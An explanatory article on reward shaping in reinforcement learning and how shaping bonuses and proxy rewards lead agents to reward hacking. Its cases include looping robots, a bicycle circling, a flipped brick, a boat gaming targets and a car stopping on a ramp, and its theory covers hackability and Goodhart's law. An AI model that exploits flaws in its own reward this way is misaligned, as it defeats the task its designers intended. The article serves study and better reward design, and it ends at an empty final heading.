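# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: how human heuristics bias agents and lead to reward hacking

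## What is reward shaping, and why is it used?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a learning task to guide the learner before it has achieved anything. It is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a number as its reward and adjusts its behavior, without being shown the right action. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games, robots, self-driving cars and language models.

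Designers add shaping rewards because the reward they care about is often rare, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. But these extra rewards encode a person's guess about how the task should be done, and the agent will maximise them along with the original reward.

### A robot in twenty rooms

In a small invented task, a robot starts in the first of twenty rooms in a row. Each room has a left door and a right door. The correct door leads to the next room, and the other leads back to the first. A coin toss for each room decided in advance which door is correct, and the doors are unmarked. In room twenty, the correct door is the exit. The robot gets a reward of 1 for going through the exit and 0 for everything else.

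The room in which the robot stands is the *state*, and the two doors are its *actions*. A *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, for instance "left in odd rooms, right in even ones". An *episode* is one run from the first room to the exit. What the robot has to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

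Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. If the robot picks twenty correct doors in a row, the reward arrives with the twentieth action, so with γ = 0.99 the return is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The discount matters in this task because with γ = 1, a robot that wandered for a year before getting out would have the same return as one that picked every door correctly.

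The *value function* gives the return expected from each state under a given policy. Under the policy that always takes the correct door, room twenty has a value of 1, room nineteen 0.99, and so on down to 0.83 for room one. The *Q-function* gives the return expected if the agent takes a particular action in a state and follows the policy afterwards. In room twenty the correct door has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong door 0.82, because the wrong door uses up one action and sends the agent back to room one.

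An agent that had the right Q-values could simply take the higher one in every room, and many algorithms learn by estimating them. The best known, Q-learning, revises one estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The old estimate for action *a* in state *s* moves a fraction α of the way towards a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, *s′*.

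### Why rare rewards can defeat learning

The robot's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A *dense* reward gives feedback at most or all steps. Sparse rewards come up often because the simplest way to state a goal is often as a yes-or-no condition. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, notes that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of performance is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but that practitioners rarely use such rewards because agents can struggle to learn from them.

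Suppose every estimate in the Q-learning formula starts at zero. If the robot opens a door and gets no reward, the best estimate in the next room is also zero, so the bracket equals zero and the door's estimate doesn't change, whether the door was right or wrong. The robot can therefore only choose at random until it reaches the exit for the first time.

Let E(n) be the average number of random actions the robot needs to make n correct choices in a row. It first needs n − 1 correct choices, which take E(n − 1) actions on average, and then makes one more choice. Half the time that choice is wrong, and the robot returns to room one and needs another E(n) actions on average. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which simplifies to E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the solution is E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For twenty rooms, that is 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million actions.

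| Correct choices needed in a row | Average number of random actions | Time at one action a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 2,046 | 34 minutes |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 24 days |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 68 years |

Each extra room doubles the wait. Faster hardware moves the wall back by a few rooms and no more.

Researchers use close relatives of this task as test problems. In the chain described in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), a wrong action ends the episode and only the last state carries a reward. The number of episodes that random exploration needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The paper treats the chain as representative of sparse-reward problems and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious for the same difficulty. If the correct action is the same in every state, a neural network can happen to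 learn "always go right" and solve the whole chain at once, so *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) picks the correct action at random for each state. A recent variant in *ReversedQ* (2026) has two combination locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, and an agent that has found the smaller reward may stop looking for the larger one.

The figure of 2.1 million is for random search, however. A robot that remembered which doors had sent it back, and never took them again, would get out after 125 actions on average. But that rule works only if someone has decided that returning to room one counts as failure, and if there are few enough rooms to remember. A robot arm or a car in traffic hardly ever encounters exactly the same state twice.

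Finding the reward is the problem of *exploration*. Once the agent has found it, it must also work out which of its many earlier decisions led to the reward, a problem Marvin Minsky named *credit assignment* in 1961. After the robot's first escape, Q-learning updates only the estimate for the correct door in room twenty. The nineteen choices that brought the robot there were just as necessary, but their estimates stay at zero. The estimate for the correct door in room nineteen changes only when the robot goes through that door again, still by luck, which takes about another million actions. Room eighteen then takes half a million, and so on back to room one. Including the first escape, the total is roughly 4.2 million actions. Algorithms that update all the recent choices together can avoid much of the work after the first escape, but they don't shorten the search for the first reward.

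### Adding a reward for progress

Shaping attacks both problems by changing what the agent trains on. In place of the task reward R, the agent receives

R′ = R + F

where F is the *shaping reward*. In the twenty rooms the designer may not know which doors are correct, yet may reasonably believe that a higher room number is a good sign. That belief is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb about how a task is done well. To turn it into a shaping reward, the designer sets F to 0.1 whenever the robot moves forward and to 0 otherwise.

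With the bonus, the robot earns a reward as soon as it chooses a correct door. It could choose at random in each room until it earns the bonus, then always use that door. It would make one wrong guess per room on average, and a wrong guess in room *k* adds *k* actions, including the walk back. Wrong guesses would therefore add an average of 210 actions to the 20 correct ones, reducing the average time to the first escape from 2.1 million actions to 230.

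Reward shaping is tempting to designers, especially when the real result comes late. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that much of what matters about a car journey, such as whether the car arrived, becomes known only at the end. When a drive lasts minutes or hours, an agent can hardly tell from its arrival alone which steering decisions were good. A small reward for keeping near the centre of the lane gives it feedback every fraction of a second.

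A dense reward is not necessarily a shaped one. In pole balancing, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays up. This reward is dense, but it also matches the goal exactly. The lane-centre reward is different because nobody cares about the centre of the lane for its own sake; good drivers just tend to be near it. People do want a car to avoid collisions and save fuel. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is not always clear in a task like driving, where no one has written down the true objective. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish hints from goals either, because it receives only the sum, R′.

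### Skinner's pigeons

The term "shaping" comes from psychology, where it means reinforcing successive approximations to the behaviour a trainer wants. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the word first appeared in "How to Teach Animals", a 1951 article by the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner.

Skinner and his colleagues learned the value of shaping when they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. The pigeon had, in effect, a sparse-reward problem. So they rewarded anything that remotely resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then selected responses that came closer. Within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box.

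To train a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot. Once it did that often, he withheld the food until it took a step towards the spot, and later until its beak touched the spot. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the shaping reward F is usually added to the task's own reward from the first episode to the last, as though Skinner had kept feeding the pigeon just for turning towards the spot.

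Some computational methods are closer to the original idea of shaping. A designer can start with an easy version of the task and make it harder as the agent improves, or can gradually remove the extra reward. Knox and colleagues describe a version of the second approach for driving. The penalty for collisions starts small, so an agent that still crashes often doesn't learn to stay parked. The penalty then rises to its true weight as the driving improves, and by the end the agent is training on the task reward alone.

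### Say what, not how

The two standard textbooks advise against putting hints in the reward. In their introduction to reinforcement learning, quoted by Booth and colleagues, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They give the example of a chess program, which should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and lose the game. Sutton and Barto would instead put knowledge about good behaviour in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same rule in their textbook on artificial intelligence, cited by Knox and colleagues: the measure should be based on the result you want in the world, not on how you think the agent should behave.

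Few designers keep to this, and Booth and colleagues note in a footnote that even Sutton and Barto do not always do so. Dyna-Q+, an agent in Sutton and Barto's book, learns a model of a maze and practises inside it. During this practice, a bonus of κ√τ is added to the reward r, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action and κ is a small constant. The bonus therefore grows the longer an action goes untried. When a shortcut opens in the maze after 3,000 steps, Dyna-Q+ switches to it, while an otherwise similar agent without the bonus never does. The bonus rewards something other than getting out of the maze, but the lapse seems mild because the bonus contains no guess about where the exit lies and applies only to imagined moves.

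The twenty rooms illustrate the problem described in the textbooks. With a bonus of 0.1 for each move forward and γ = 0.99, a robot that walks straight out has a return of about 2.6, made up of 1.8 in bonuses and 0.8 for the exit. A robot that walks as far as room twenty, takes the wrong door and starts again collects nineteen bonuses on every lap, and its return is about 9.5. The bonus that cut the first escape to 230 actions therefore makes never leaving the best policy under R′, and a more capable learner would discover this sooner. Walking out is best again if the bonus is below about 0.011, a threshold that few people would guess by looking at the task.

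The robot's laps are a case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gains the reward it is optimising in a way that fails or harms the intended task. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward. They warn that the flaw can be hard to see because shaping may visibly speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. The classic example is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Not every bonus changes the goal, so each one has to be checked. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form, which they call potential-based.

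## How can a well-meant bonus produce the wrong behaviour?

A bonus usually makes sense for the step at which the agent earns it. Riding towards a destination is better than riding away from it, and a gripper is more useful next to a brick than at the far end of the table. But an agent maximises its return over the whole episode, and a designer who judges the bonus one step at a time can miss how it affects that total. The agent may find a way to earn the same bonus repeatedly. It may stay near the goal because reaching it would stop the bonuses, or end the episode immediately because every further step brings a penalty. It may also follow the method the bonus encourages when a better one exists.

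### Collecting the bonus in a loop

The robot that walked laps of the twenty rooms was collecting its bonus in a loop, and the same thing can happen in a smaller example. In slides presenting the work of Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen draws four states with a goal beyond the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move from one state to the next towards the goal. A step forward now gives 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and then back to where it started.

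Klassen does not discount later rewards, so the laps add up without limit and the loop beats any prize at the goal. With discounting, the outcome depends on γ. Going straight to the goal from the first state has a return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

and stepping back and forth between the first two states for ever has a return of

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Looping for ever | Going to the goal |
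|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.995 | 101 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |

Every row of the table uses the same costs, bonus and prize. The loop earns half a point per move on average, so repeating it forever is worth about 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The agent gets the 100-point prize at the goal only once, so the prize's value hardly changes with γ. Just above γ = 0.995, the best policy switches from finishing the task to repeating the loop forever.

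Designers seldom choose the discount factor γ with the bonus in mind. They tend to raise it when a task is long, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 moves away is discounted to less than 1/20,000 of its value. Long tasks with distant rewards are also the ones that most need shaping. A designer may therefore add a bonus and raise γ for the same reason, although the two cause harm only in combination.

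As in the twenty rooms, a small enough bonus would avoid the problem. Here the limit is 2, but finding it requires knowing the smallest penalty for completing a loop in the task, which is easy with four states and hard with a robot arm. The designer can instead limit how often the agent earns the bonus. *ELLA* (2021), a method for agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, rewards the agent for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one. It caps the bonus for each simple instruction in each episode, and a careful choice of cap ensures that no failed attempt earns as much as the best successful one. If the agent in Klassen's example earned its 3 only on first reaching a state, the bonuses would total 9, and every lap after that would reduce its total reward by 2.

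An agent can get stuck in a loop without travelling anywhere. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists several published cases. In one, a soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In another, a boat in a racing game kept crashing into the same obstacles.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. The second task is difficult because the agent has to stay upright and find its way at the same time. They used Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action.

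In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it headed towards the goal, with no penalty for heading in the opposite direction. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues).

Because the goal is so far away, half of such a circle brings the bicycle closer by roughly the circle's diameter, 40 to 100 metres, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. If the reward had been proportional to the metres gained, 10 to 25 laps would have given the agent as much reward as the whole ride to the goal, and it could have kept circling for more.

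One remedy is to subtract as much reward for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as it receives for each metre it moves closer, so that riding a full circle gains it nothing. Ng and colleagues generalised this idea with their potential function. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task by using one neural network to balance and another to steer.

Later accounts differ from the original. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* the bicycle rides in small circles and obtains infinite reward, and in *ELLA* it circles the goal. The original circles were up to 100 metres across and nowhere near the goal. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), also describe a different reward from Randløv and Alstrøm's. In the slides, the agent earns a bonus for staying balanced, and it rides in circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. Such a bonus can still cause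 problems, because rewarding every moment of an episode gives the agent a reason to make the episode last.

### Staying close without arriving

Suppose a drone earns 100 for landing on a pad, which ends the episode. To help it find the pad, the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step it spends directly above it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, landing now is worth 100 and hovering forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200.

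We can also compare landing now with landing one step later. Waiting one step earns the drone 2 and reduces the value of the 100-point landing reward by 1%, or 1. The same is true at every later step, so the drone never lands. In general, it will hover if the reward per step for hovering exceeds (1 − γ) times the reward for landing. At γ = 0.999, just over 0.1 per step is enough. If the episode had a time limit, the drone would land on the last step allowed, and a designer who checked only whether it landed might not notice anything wrong.

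*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes precautions against this. Its agent moves through a network of street-level panoramas and has reached the goal when it comes within 100 metres. An early reward starts at 200 metres and is a fraction of the goal reward:

(200 − distance in metres) / 100

At 150 metres from the goal, the early reward is half the reward for arriving. If the agent earned it on every step, waiting there for two steps would be worth as much as arriving. So the agent earns the early reward only once per panorama, and only while it is getting closer to the goal. Even then, a longer route can earn slightly more than a shorter one. The paper's results count only the rewards for reaching the goal, so this flaw cannot inflate them.

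### Ending the episode early

A cost for every step has the opposite effect. Designers often use one to ask for speed. Take the row of states again, without the bonus, and make it N states long. Give the agent one more action: it can fall over, which costs 1 like any other move and ends the episode. Walking to the goal takes N moves, of which all but the last cost 1. At γ = 0.99 the return works out at

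200 × 0.99ᴺ⁻¹ − 100

The return for reaching the goal is 94 with four states, 22 with 50 and −1.03 with 71. Falling over immediately has a return of −1, so in a row of 71 or more states that is the agent's best option, even though it could reach the goal and collect the 100.

Raising the discount factor helps in this case. At γ = 0.999, walking remains the better choice up to 97 states because the distant prize counts for more. But in the loop, the same change made the agent abandon the goal.

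The designer could increase the penalty for falling. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of penalties of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100, so if the penalty for a fall is more than 100, the agent never gains by falling to escape them. But a heavy penalty for accidents can also produce the wrong behaviour. The self-driving agent, for example, learns to stay parked if the penalty is heavy while it is still a poor driver that crashes often.

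Adding the same small amount to the reward at every step can change an agent's behaviour if its actions decide when the episode ends. A positive amount gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative amount gives it a reason to end it sooner. In a task that never ends, the addition is harmless because every policy gains or loses the same total.

### A hint that limits the result

A bonus can also lower performance without producing any odd behaviour. Suppose a humanoid robot has to run as fast as it can, and its task reward is its speed in metres per second. The designer, thinking of how people run, adds a bonus of *w* times a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the robot's gait resembles a human one. With a human gait, the robot reaches 3 metres per second and scores 1. With another gait that suits its motors and joints better, it reaches 4 metres per second and scores 0.2.

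The total reward is 3 + *w* for the human gait and 4 + 0.2*w* for the other, so the human gait scores higher whenever *w* is above 1.25. With *w* = 2, the totals are 5 and 4.4, and the robot gives up a quarter of the speed it could have reached. It would still appear to run well, so the designer would notice the loss only if they already knew about the faster gait, which the learning algorithm was supposed to find.

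Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the task is to make a robot walk like a person, the faster gait is a mistake. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) likewise treats it as a fault when a high-scoring solution does not resemble the intended movement.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Their example of a desirable one is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. A bonus for moves that experts expect would have favoured other moves over it.

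### The upside-down brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The task reward was 1 while the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. Random movements were very unlikely to lead to a grasp and then a stack, so Popov and colleagues added rewards for the stages in between:

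| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Approach to the brick | Rises as the fingers get closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approach to the stacking site | Rises as the held brick gets closer | 0.25 to 0.5 |

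The heuristic is in the second line. Popov and colleagues explain that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But one version they tried during reward design measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the agent flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward without holding anything.

The arm earned a fixed reward for having the brick's bottom face above 3 cm. Flipping the brick upside down on the table put that face on top, which was enough to earn the reward. Stacking it upside down on the other brick would have been harder and earned the same amount. The story is widely known from a DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues, which said the agent was rewarded for the height of the bottom face. That sounds as if more height meant more reward, and a reader on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site where the article also appeared,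 asked why the arm did not stack the brick upside down. A co-author replied in the comments that the reward was fixed.

Popov and colleagues found two other failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the agent kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

### Is the goal wrong, or has learning stalled?

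At γ = 0.999, looping between two states for ever earns the agent more discounted reward than going to the goal, so more training would not send it there. The upside-down brick is probably a different kind of failure, in which the agent stopped at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. If the rewards were the published ones, an upside-down brick earned 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 over an episode, and a stacked brick earned four times as much per step, so the best policy was still to stack the bricks.

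Krakovna and colleagues blame behaviour of this kind on a misspecified task rather than on the learning algorithm, but in the brick example both contributed. The wrong measuring point made it worthwhile to flip the brick, and the agent's search was not good enough to discover that stacking earned more.

Popov and colleagues saw such stalls when they compared several sets of rewards on the same brick-stacking task, with ten agents for each set. With the task reward alone, the agents did not learn to stack. Adding a bonus for grasping taught them to grasp, but slowly. When they also earned a reward for reaching the brick, they learned to grasp much sooner but got no further. Only the full set, which included the two rewards that vary smoothly with distance, produced agents that could stack. Stacking earned the most under every set, so the bonuses had not changed the best behaviour, but the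 smaller sets failed to lead the agents to it.

Popov and colleagues then started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. With only the bonus for grasping, some agents now learned the whole task. Since the rewards were the same as before, the earlier failure must have been due to inadequate exploration.

A rough calculation shows how an agent can get stuck holding the brick. Suppose 100 steps remain. Holding on earns 0.25 × 100 = 25. Letting go and placing the brick takes 5 steps with no reward, then earns 95 if the stack holds and nothing if it falls apart. Trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 26% of the time. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries earns an average of 9.5 by trying, so it learns to keep holding the brick and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

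The risk of falling can also keep an agent from learning to move. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a controller for a bicycle robot, which earns a constant reward for each step it stays up and further rewards for matching a target speed and heading. It weights the tracking rewards more heavily than the survival reward so that the agent doesn't settle on a "stand-still" policy.

Suppose, for illustration, that survival earns 1 per step, riding earns an extra *w*, and a beginner has a 1% chance of falling at each step when it rides and none when it stands still. At γ = 0.99, standing still is worth 100 and riding is worth (1 + *w*)/0.0199, or about 50 × (1 + *w*), so riding is better for the beginner only if *w* is more than about 0.99. For an expert that never falls, riding is better with any positive *w*. With a small *w*, riding would therefore still be the best policy, but a beginner would never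 start to learn it.

A designer who can produce the intended behaviour, by hand or from a demonstration, can tell the two failures apart by comparing the reward it would earn with the reward the agent's behaviour earns. In the four-state example at γ = 0.999, going to the goal earns 106 and looping earns 501, so the reward is at fault. In the bicycle case, Randløv and Alstrøm established that riding in circles earned a reward, but their remark does not show whether it earned more than reaching the goal would have.

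The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Longer training or better exploration may help an agent that has stalled. If the best policy under the reward is wrong, better learning can make the behaviour worse. Krakovna and colleagues warn that when a task is even slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

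## How is reward shaping related to reward hacking?

Shaping is one of several causes of reward hacking, and it can also do harm without causing hacking. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles hacked its reward because of a shaping bonus. The humanoid given a bonus for a human gait did what its designer asked, but more slowly than it could have, which hardly counts as hacking. An agent can also hack a reward that contains no shaping if its designers specified the task reward incorrectly.

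In each case the agent trains on a *proxy reward*, a reward that differs from the task reward. A proxy can be a shaped reward R′ = R + F, a sensor reading, a game score or a set of software tests.

### A boat race without a bonus

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learning agent, tested on the game, that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

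Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as a failure of reward shaping, in which the shaping reward came from hitting targets. According to OpenAI, however, the trainers added no bonus. They used the game's own score and assumed it would reflect finishing the race.

The game's makers may well have placed the targets to lead players round the course, and in that loose sense the score was shaped. But shaping in the sense of R + F requires a task reward R, which here should have been a reward for finishing, and the trainers had not supplied one. Without the points for targets, the agent would have had nothing to learn from. Making the points potential-based would not have helped either, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, and when that reward is zero everywhere, all ways of driving are equally good.

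### When can a proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be safe however an agent goes about improving it. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and J₂ is the expected return under the proxy. An agent that switches from π′ to π therefore gains proxy reward and loses true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

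Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are not hackable, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than another set while being worth less to the owner.

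That holds only if the robot never chooses at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 from the proxy on average but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The first robot scores higher on the proxy even though the second is worth more to the owner.

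The main theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that this holds beyond the example. It applies to any environment with a finite number of states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The rewards may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, one that picks actions with fixed probabilities in each state, then two rewards are unhackable in only two cases: one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the first case.

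The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose between policies at random once, at the start, and then keeps to its choice. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst policy, and we can rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Now suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. An agent that instead chooses the best or worst policy with equal probability scores 0.5 on both, on average. Switching to this random choice raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. To rule out every such switch, each policy must score the same on both rewards, so both rank the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the harder case, in which the agent randomizes again at every step.

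The theorem also applies to policies with close to the best proxy return and to nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to either group does not help. Other unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only for a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, such as all the deterministic ones.

This condition is hard for a shaping reward to meet. Unless one of the two rewards is constant, R′ has to rank all policies in the same order as R, including the bad ones. Potential-based shaping does this because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount. A bonus that keeps the best policy the same can still change the order of the others. In the twenty rooms, a bonus of 0.005 per forward move is small enough that walking straight out remains best. But R′ ranks a robot that walks laps for ever and never leaves, with a return of about 0.48, above one that wastes 200 actions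 in room one and then walks out, with a return of 0.12.

A good learner would still walk straight out, so this pair of rewards is hackable but probably harmless. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". One trivial misranking is enough to make a pair hackable, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely an agent is to find it or how much damage would result. The definition also counts policies that the proxy reward scores too low. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot was never likely to do that by accident.

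### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic set of experiments on how often plausible proxy rewards go wrong. They used four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars in highway traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate true reward.

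| Type of flaw | Example from traffic | Proxies for which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: the right measure over too small an area | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the agents' capability, by increasing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five bad cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

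One of these drops occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes and used average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. The cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

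The five cases may not all be failures. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. The larger agents kept the patient safer but made treatment more expensive, a trade-off many patients would choose. In Riverraid, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as its network grew, and its game score also rose.

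The nine proxies replaced the task reward or changed its terms, and none was a bonus added to guide the agent. The experiments are still relevant to shaping because a heuristic is also a measure that seems to correlate with success.

### Goodhart's law

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive, and hacking occurred anyway. The exception was average speed at the ramp, which correlated negatively with the true reward.

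This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes the popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results, for instance, are a fair guide to knowledge until the incentive to do well is strong enough to make students cheat.

Designers usually get their heuristics from watching ordinary behaviour. For example, good drivers keep near the lane centre, but they also try to reach a destination and avoid hitting things. An agent rewarded only for its lane position doesn't need to do either. It can get a perfect score by parking in the middle of the lane, and it loses reward if it swerves to avoid a cyclist.

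*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that arise under some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so in their traffic high average speed goes with short commutes, but the optimised agent goes to the rare states where it doesn't.

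By this definition, the humanoid with the gait bonus is a case of underperformance. If it ran at 2 metres per second before training and reaches 3 with the bonus, it has improved, even though 4 was possible. The classification depends on the base policy, so if the robot had already run at 3.5 before training, reaching only 3 would count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues retested three of Pan's settings, though for insulin they made the patient's health the true reward and let the proxy put more weight on saving money. They also trained agents with a penalty for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better:

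| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the traffic result 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the penalty, optimising the same proxy improved results in all three settings, which supports the explanation that the harm comes from departing from the base policy's behaviour. In the pandemic task, though, the penalty limited the agent to about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward, presumably because much better policies behave very differently from the base policy.

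Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and a proxy often remains useful under strong optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds, rewards and proxies. Each proxy blended the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of the combinations, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. In the rest, the strongest optimisation achieved at least as much true reward as any weaker level. Because people do not choose heuristics at random, this figure does not estimate how often shaping fails.

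A proxy based on more evidence can safely be optimised further, but the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies proxies learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion. The result concerns learned rewards for language models, but a handwritten heuristic is often based on much less evidence than a thousand comparisons.

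### Do more capable agents hack more?

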